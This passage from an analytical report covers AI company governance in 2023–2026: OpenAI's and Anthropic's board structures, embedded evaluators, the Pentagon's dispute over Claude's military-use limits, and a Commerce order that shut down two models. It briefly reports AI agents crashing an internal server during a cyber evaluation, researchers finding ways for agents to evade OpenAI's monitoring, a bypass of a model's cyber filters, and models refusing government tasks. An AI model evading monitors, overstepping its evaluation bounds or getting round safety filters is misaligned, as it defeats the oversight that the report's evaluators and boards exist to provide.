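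The directors had the legal right to remove Altman. A law firm that reviewed the affair for the new board concluded in March 2024 that they had acted within their broad discretion, although Altman's conduct had not required his removal. But they could not make anyone stay. Employees could leave easily because Microsoft offered to match their pay, and California does not enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. Staying would probably have cost them more, since investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal was unlikely to survive the crisis. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and owned the computers it ran on, so it could have rebuilt much of the company itself. Investors had no vote, but they could refuse to put in more money.

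Helen Toner, one of the four directors, reportedly told executives that even OpenAI's collapse could be consistent with its mission. That might be true of a laboratory whose work would end with it, but the same people would have continued OpenAI's work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit had any say. If the directors had refused to back down, the nonprofit would have lost its only way to hold that work to the mission.

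The directors weakened their position by giving staff no reasons they could evaluate. The law firm also found that the dismissal had not been about product safety or the pace of development. The episode is therefore better evidence about whether a board can remove a popular chief executive than about whether it can hold back a dangerous model, a decision that would give staff less reason to quit. Still, a mass threat to leave works just as well when the directors are right.

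### A promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project." OpenAI was worried that a late race would leave no time for safety precautions. No other promise by a leading AI company is as demanding, because OpenAI would have to give up its business when a rival's lead made that most painful.

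The trigger for OpenAI's promise is vague. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, and a typical condition "might be" a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within two years. OpenAI would estimate that chance itself and decide whether the rival's values and safety work were good enough, so if it disliked its rivals' values, it could keep the promise without ever acting on it. Several American companies are now within months of one another, so it is unclear what coming close "before we do" would mean.

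The promise in OpenAI's Charter to step aside still formally stands. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, found that the promise would have lapsed by default under an earlier version of the plan. In the final version, OpenAI agreed to keep publishing the Charter as the principles it will use to pursue its mission. But in April 2026 the company also published a new set of principles that no longer mentions stepping aside (Euronews, 2026). OpenAI has not repealed the Charter or explained how the two documents fit together.

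### The 2025 recapitalisation of OpenAI

The 2023 crisis set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Investors had seen how much power the nonprofit had over their money. The company first planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after public criticism and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. State attorneys general supervise charities, so they had a say over the nonprofit's assets. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court, and Delaware issued a statement of no objection.

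In return, the two states obtained conditions, most of which appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The nonprofit keeps the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors through a special class of shares, and it can remove them. On safety and security issues, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has an effective right of approval over the corporation's safety decisions, and it can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

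These conditions are much harder to change than a safety framework. Both parties must consent in writing to end the memorandum, and disputes go to a San Francisco court. The nonprofit must also give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the corporation's mission, or a cut in the rights attached to its special shares. None of the company frameworks has an outside party protecting its terms in this way, though here that party is an elected official who can also agree to loosen them. One observer told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for changes if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

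OpenAI's nonprofit still gave up some control. According to Not For Private Gain, the old structure gave the nonprofit management-level control of the business and authority over any AGI the company built, and the new one does not. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business.

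Some later evidence goes against Weissman. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said nobody pushed back. His account does not show how long the formal delays lasted or how much money was at stake, so it supports only the conclusion that the power works in ordinary conditions.

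The committee's independence is weaker than its powers. Delaware required that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, not sit on the corporation's board (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). As of September 2026, Kolter was the only director who met this requirement, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Two directors who joined in July sat on both boards and ran companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The review found no public sign that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has its own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation.

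The Hugging Face breach shows why staff would matter. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required." The evaluation's AI agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI has since assigned the committee to oversee the investigation, but it has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about these warnings at the time.

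### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from the start, and it added a body of five trustees. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes them as people with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise who are insulated from any financial interest in the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They hold a special class of stock, Class T, which pays nothing but lets them elect and remove some of the directors. The lawyers who designed the trust explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that this number would rise in stages to a majority of the board.

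When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it said that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, because the arrangement was experimental. It didn't publish the percentage. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had therefore not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. "Powerless" is too strong, since a large supermajority is hard to assemble and a simple majority was not enough. But outsiders could not tell how strong the trust was without knowing the percentage. As late as October 2026, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, still had to guess at the mechanism because the trust agreement remained unpublished.

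In practice, vacancies weakened the trust more than shareholders did. The trust fills four of the board's seven seats. Jay Kreps, one of the directors it chose, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees, who were responsible for filling his seat, had not done so by late October. For at least five months, the trust therefore had no majority, with three directors chosen by the trust and three by others. As loops points out, the company's certificate of incorporation let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie.

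When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it changed who elects the three directors outside the trust's control. Before the listing, ordinary shareholders chose two of them and preferred investors chose one. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders as a group hold a single share with 50.1% of the general vote, which lets them fill all three seats. The public divides the remaining 49.9%. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in the group for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), but the trust's share has no end date.

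The supermajority clause probably protects the trust from outside investors. If the clause survives in its old form and counts all votes, no group of public shareholders can reach a supermajority without the founders. The founders cannot reach one alone either, but they would need far fewer allies than anyone else.

The listing also gave employees a role in choosing one of the trust's four directors, who holds a "designated" seat. If the trust fills that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. The trust controls only three of the seven board seats without that director, so the seat decides whether it has a majority. Mowshowitz (2026) may be referring to this rule in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* when writing that the founders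 and employees together can overrule the trust.

OpenAI's employees defeated its board in 2023 because they held shares in the company and were loyal to Altman. Anthropic has given its employees a formal vote on a narrow question, which is better than leaving them to threaten a walkout. They might well side with the trust, since many joined the company because of its concern with safety. But unlike the trustees, they own stock, and a long delay could lower its price.

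### Stopping a profitable release within a week

Suppose that a week before a model's release, testers find that it gives unskilled people effective help with cyberattacks. The company expects billions in revenue from the model, a rival has just released something similar, and the chief executive wants to go ahead.

At OpenAI, the first difficulty is getting the news to the committee. Kolter is entitled to the information the corporation's board regularly receives and to any other safety information that reaches it, so if management doesn't tell the board until Friday, he may not find out until then. Once the committee knows, it can order a halt the same day, without finding that the model has crossed a threshold or getting a vote from investors. If the company released the model anyway, it would be breaking its contract with the nonprofit, and California could take it to court.

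OpenAI's management would do better to persuade the safety committee than to defy it. Directors may consider only the mission, so they could not weigh the lost billions, but management could still argue that humanity is safer if OpenAI stays ahead of a careless rival, or that defenders need the model before attackers get one. These arguments may be right, but a director whose company profits if they are is badly placed to judge them. As of September, every committee member except Kolter sat on both the nonprofit's board and the company's. The nonprofit's board could also narrow the committee's authority. It would have to notify the attorney general in advance, but the memorandum's 21-day notice period does not cover this change, and the memorandum sets no other minimum.

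At Anthropic the chief executive can stop a release, as Amodei did in November when he paused the general release of new frontier models. The trustees could not order a halt if he wanted to go ahead. The trust seems able to stop company decisions only through the directors it elects, although *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, credits it with the power to stop them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the offering document gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. The Responsible Scaling Policy requires their approval only when the company's safety case relies heavily on the risks that rivals pose.

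The trustees would have to work through the board, calling their directors on Tuesday to ask for an emergency meeting. The law protects those directors if they choose safety over profit but does not require them to. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, are not allowed to consider profit at all on such a question. If all four trust seats were filled and the four directors voted together, they could block the release. If one seat were empty and the other directors opposed them, the vote would be tied, and Amodei could break the tie under the certificate in force before the listing. The trustees could remove a director who voted against their wishes, but finding a replacement within a week would be hard, and a dispute over the designated seat could go to the employees.

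OpenAI's structure can therefore stop a release faster. Anthropic's trust is better suited to slower conflicts, because it appoints its own members and they have no business to protect, so over several years they can build a board that takes safety seriously. Anthropic's founders could also use their 50.1% to resist shareholders who wanted a release that the board had stopped. That protection depends on the founders' judgement, since no outsider could outvote them if they wanted the release too.

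A long halt would be expensive for either company. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand before the listing. At that scale, a week's delay makes little difference, but six months without a new product might. A partner that supplies the computers can then put pressure on the company even without voting rights, much as Microsoft did in 2023. Amazon and Google, which sell Anthropic computing power, hold mostly non-voting shares.

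### Evaluators with access to the companies

A board can use its powers only if it knows what is happening, and in autumn 2026 both companies let outsiders look inside. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to employees', and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have narrower rights to publish.

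A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI named four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for inspecting AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

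Redaction matters less when the evaluator has seen the missing text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had already drawn on five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of a report. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. It agreed, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, but told readers that examples withheld from the public had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

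Delay is a more serious problem in an emergency. A report published three weeks after a release cannot stop it, and none of these evaluators has the power to stop a release anyway. They rely on the company or its board to act on their findings, which sometimes happens. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents and found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. It now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as Astra.

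Evaluators are in a weaker position than the bank examiners they are compared to. Examiners work for a regulator that can restrict or close the bank, and the bank cannot ask them to leave. AI companies invited the evaluators and can stop inviting them. A company that did so would lose some goodwill, but it would lose the least when a frightening finding had made the evaluator most useful.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

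Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

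OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth. Both could be partly right if the researchers broke company policy by sharing something while doing what they reasonably believed was their job. A company needs rules about what employees may share, particularly when an unreleased model can find unknown flaws in other people's software. The November agreements at least define what evaluators may see. Before then, it was easier for an employee to misjudge what was allowed, and for the company to decide afterwards what had been allowed.

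Whoever was right, another researcher who notices a problem in the week before a release now has a reason to check with a lawyer before calling METR. The Safety and Security Committee has no known staff of its own, so it needs researchers to speak up quickly. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority to address it. It does not list private evaluators such as METR.

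## The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic lift its limits on military use

Boards, trusts and evaluators exist to stop a company's executives from dropping its commitments too easily. In early 2026 the US government pressed Anthropic to drop a commitment that its executives wanted to keep. Anthropic barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a human decision. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the department labelled the company a risk to national security.

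### From a contract to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the mostly undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for instance, but always contained the two bans. The Pentagon accepted the bans at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

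That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

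Two episodes that winter made the Pentagon more suspicious. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. Then, after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in the operation. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

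On 9 January the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and the department's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

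Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon that kind of access. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told all military contractors to end any commercial activity with the company. The Pentagon itself would keep using Claude for up to six months.

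Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March. The next day, as Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that "we are very close here."

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to the military and the other as essential to it.

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require a company to accept orders that he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them before those of its other customers. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. He does not have to declare an emergency first. Anyone who wilfully disobeys can face up to a year in prison. In March 2020 Trump used the act to make General Motors accept orders for ventilators, although the company was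 already preparing to build them.

Whether this power could remove Anthropic's limits depends on what the president orders. If he ordered the model the Pentagon already had, without the two bans, nobody would have to change the software, because the bans were only contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. The government would have a strong argument for such an order, because the act covers anyone the president finds capable of filling an order, and Anthropic was already supplying this model.

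Anthropic could reply that the Commerce Department's rules under the act let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms of sale. The government would probably answer that this phrase covers matters such as price and delivery, not how the military uses what it buys. The rules were written with steel and machine parts in mind, and sellers of those goods rarely care about the distinction between terms of sale and limits on use.

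An order to train a new model for the banned uses would be harder to defend. The same rules let a supplier turn down an order for something it does not supply, and giving a customer priority is very different from redesigning the product. Such an order might also violate the First Amendment. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, argues that the Pentagon's demand would have forced Anthropic to create new Claude models that would carry out the banned uses. In the 2023 case *303 Creative*, the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites whose message she rejected, and Özden thinks the same principle protects Anthropic. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, similarly argued in its *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiffs Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the First Amendment protects Claude's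 safeguards as design choices. It is unclear whether judges would treat training a model as expression, especially if the government said it needed the model for a war.

Hegseth never invoked the act, so no court has settled either question.

### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified systems. It said it shared Anthropic's concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and published parts of the contract over the following days. After criticism, it added stronger wording on surveillance in early March.

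| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Most military uses, with two banned outright | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not independently direct such weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | Compliance with existing law, plus a later ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans |
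| Technical control | None once the Pentagon had the model | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safety filters and security-cleared staff |

Amodei told Anthropic's employees in a leaked memo that the safeguards OpenAI had agreed to were "safety theater". That seems a fair description of the weapons clause. Anthropic's ban applied even to lawful uses, whereas OpenAI's clause mostly repeated limits the government had already set for itself. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is an internal directive, which its leaders can rewrite without asking Congress. OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so later changes would not loosen the terms. The amended surveillance clause is closer to Anthropic's, although the word "intentional" leaves room for collecting Americans' data incidentally.

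OpenAI appears to have kept more technical control than Anthropic had. If OpenAI's description is accurate, it can filter the Pentagon's requests while the model is running. Yet the Pentagon's stated fear about Anthropic was that the company would alter or disable Claude during an operation. This suggests that the Pentagon objected more to a supplier openly claiming the right to refuse than to a supplier being able to interrupt its software.

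### The ruling in California

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, which define a supply chain risk differently and send disputes to different courts. Anthropic therefore sued in both California and Washington, D.C., on 9 March.

The law at issue in California covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's designation of Anthropic under that law. In *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, she noted that the government had never before applied the label to a domestic company. She also noted that Hegseth's order to contractors would have barred a company from working for the military if it used Claude for its customer service chatbot.

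On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The law also gave Hegseth no power to tell contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic on unrelated business.

Lin relied heavily on how little evidence the Pentagon had. Its whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, which warned that Anthropic might have a back door into Claude. By August the government had largely abandoned that claim. Anthropic could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the Pentagon tested each new version before approving it. The government also had not acted as if it feared Anthropic. It had threatened to declare the company essential, it had continued negotiating after the designation, and by April agencies were working with Anthropic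 on its new Mythos model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier, but wrote that an "empty invocation of national security" did not allow it to punish critics.

### The ruling in Washington

The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears these cases, refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

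In May, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the judges that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government could choose not to buy it (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The court ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He gave "manipulate" its broad dictionary sense of skilfully controlling something, which requires no bad motive. The question, he wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The lack of a remote off switch did not change his conclusion, because the military would need new versions of Claude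 and Anthropic would train those too.

Katsas also rejected the claim of retaliation. He reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon gave it more work, and that Hegseth acted only when the company refused a contract term. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes this passage at length. The argument about timing is good, but it omits the point that most impressed Lin, that a buyer who merely dislikes a contract term does not usually forbid thousands of other companies to trade with the seller. Katsas had less reason to consider this, because the order banning that trade was before the California court.

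Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Hers is the better reading of the law, since Anthropic had written its limits into a contract that the Pentagon signed, and telling a customer in advance what a product may not do is not sabotage. The majority's worry about restrictions inside the model has more force, because a customer may discover those only when a request fails.

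The two rulings conflict less over what the laws mean than their outcomes suggest. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) points out that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition. But the rulings flatly disagree on why the Pentagon acted.

### The claim of urgency

The 2018 law has its own escape clause. An agency must normally warn a supplier and let it respond before excluding it, but the agency's head may delay both steps after finding that "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Hegseth used the clause and sent Anthropic his supporting material on 19 March, after the exclusion had taken effect. Anthropic objected, and on 3 June Hegseth refused to change his mind.

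Anthropic told the court that there had been no real urgency. The Pentagon had negotiated for months, planned to keep using Claude for up to six more months, and had known about the two bans since the beginning. The majority held that any mistake was harmless because Anthropic had since had a chance to respond and had failed to persuade Hegseth. Hegseth therefore declared the urgency, acted on it and judged the objection. On this reasoning, an agency loses nothing by falsely claiming urgency if it later confirms its own decision, much as the imaginary company in the earlier example loses nothing by declaring an emergency.

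The majority was just as lenient in applying the requirement to look for less intrusive measures. Katsas wrote that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than accept the delay and uncertainty of examining every use of Claude. That makes some sense during a war, but Katsas was excusing Hegseth from a comparison that Congress required.

Neither case is over. An appeal against Lin's March order reached the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, on 2 April, according to Anthropic's (2026) brief to the D.C. Circuit. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is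 Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, expects Congress's account of the threats it had in mind to help the company.

### Who should decide on military use

The government's argument is strongest in the middle of an operation. If the Pentagon had to call a company for permission, or if a model refused an order because it was trained to be cautious, soldiers could die because of a judgement made in San Francisco. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. A military that buys from several companies would also have to remember a different list of forbidden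 uses for each. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, and courts and Congress can restrain him, but Amodei is not elected. Amodei himself accepted that the Pentagon, and not private companies, makes military decisions.

Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier knows the limits of its product. The company's engineers had tested Claude and thought it would make lethal mistakes if it chose targets by itself. A tool can be unfit for a lawful use, and a manufacturer of aircraft parts would not sign a contract permitting any lawful load. On surveillance, Anthropic claimed that the law had not kept up with the technology. Government agencies can buy data about Americans from commercial brokers, and AI makes it easy to combine such data into a detailed picture of nearly anyone. A company that refuses to help with this is not overruling the government, which can still build its own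 system or buy another.

Both arguments can be right because they concern different moments. A supplier that sets its conditions before a sale leaves the buyer time to go elsewhere, while one that can interrupt a weapon in use has something close to the veto Hegseth described. Anthropic mostly did the former. But if Michael reported it correctly, the arrangement for requesting exceptions by telephone let the company decide during an emergency whether the military's need was serious enough, and no army could sensibly rely on that. Anthropic could instead have offered exceptions under conditions agreed beforehand, with a report to Congress or an inspector general afterwards.

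The government's argument justifies choosing another supplier, and perhaps keeping Claude out of weapons systems that other contractors build. It does not justify a ban at agencies with no military role, which would have kept Claude from people designing a website for an arts fund. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling lets the government use a protection against foreign spies to pressure ordinary suppliers over contract terms.

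### What the refusal cost and what it protected

Anthropic kept both bans through a public ultimatum, a presidential order and a threat of compulsion. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts. Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, although part of that figure was a forecast made for a court. It still completed a record sale of shares in November. Parts of the government also wanted its help. The National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly using Mythos by the spring, and Amodei signed the White House accord four days after losing in Washington.

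Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in the same week that it defended its limits on military use, though both promises were expensive. Its argument for dropping the pledge, that one company's restraint achieves little, applied to the military limits as well, as OpenAI's agreement showed within hours. A likelier explanation for the difference is that the pledge threatened the whole business, whereas the Pentagon was one of many customers. The bans were also simple enough that everyone would notice if Anthropic abandoned them, and its founders had described such limits as part of the reason the company existed. A company that depended on the military for most of its income might have given way.

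Anthropic's refusal protected only its own conduct. Americans are no safer from mass surveillance if another supplier's model can do the work, and the ban on autonomous weapons now binds a company the Pentagon does not use. The refusal may still have helped strengthen the surveillance wording in OpenAI's contract, because the public argument about Anthropic had led people to read that contract closely.

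Limits in a statute would have done better on this point because they would have bound the Pentagon whichever company it bought from. A contract for "any lawful use" would have excluded whatever the statute prohibited. Hegseth could not have removed the limits by threatening a supplier, and Congress would have had to vote in public to change them. The OpenAI and Google employees who filed a brief in support of Anthropic would not have had to worry about whether their own employers would give in.

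But the executive still has to apply a statute, often in secret, and the 2018 law shows how little general wording can constrain it. Judges stopped Hegseth where Congress had written "adversary" but let him proceed where it had written "any person". They also required very little to satisfy the duties to give notice and seek milder measures. A law requiring "appropriate" human control of weapons would probably work no better in a war. An effective law would need to name the forbidden act, such as letting software select and kill a person without a human decision, and say who may allow an exception and for how long. Someone outside the Pentagon would also have to learn of violations and be able to challenge them in court. Anthropic could sue over its designation because it had lost business, but an American whose data a secret program had searched would probably never find out.

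## The forced shutdown of two Anthropic models in June 2026

The Pentagon could punish Anthropic for refusing its terms, but it never tried to force the company to accept them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further, sending Anthropic a private letter backed by criminal penalties. Within hours the company had switched off its two newest models worldwide. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order setting up a voluntary review of such models.

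### The voluntary review

The Trump administration came into office promising to leave AI developers alone. It began to reconsider in April, when Anthropic announced that an earlier Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June, was a compromise. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to design a framework with AI companies. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a company could choose to give the government a covered model up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it.

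The order gave nobody the power to block a release. It also disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Companies could easily take this as a promise, but the disclaimer applies only to the section about frontier models, and a later section preserves agencies' existing legal authority. An agency that already had a suitable power could therefore use it without violating the order. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, warned on 8 June that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

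### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, almost eight weeks before the framework was due. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong filters against requests that could help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and only a small group of organisations could use it, for cyber defence. US and British government testers had tried to break Fable's safeguards before the release.

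Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's shareholders and suppliers, then found a way around Fable's filters. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

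Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Export rules normally state publicly which items need a licence for which destinations. The requirement in an is-informed letter takes effect at once, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment about customers in China, and that it does not publish them.

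The letter covered foreigners inside the United States through a rule on "deemed exports". The rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Showing it to an Indian engineer in San Francisco counts as sending it to India, unless the engineer is a permanent resident. Lutnick applied the same reasoning to people who only used the models. He wrote that "until further notice" Anthropic needed a licence before providing Mythos or Fable to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

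Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. The letter also covered the company's own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### The evidence about the bypass

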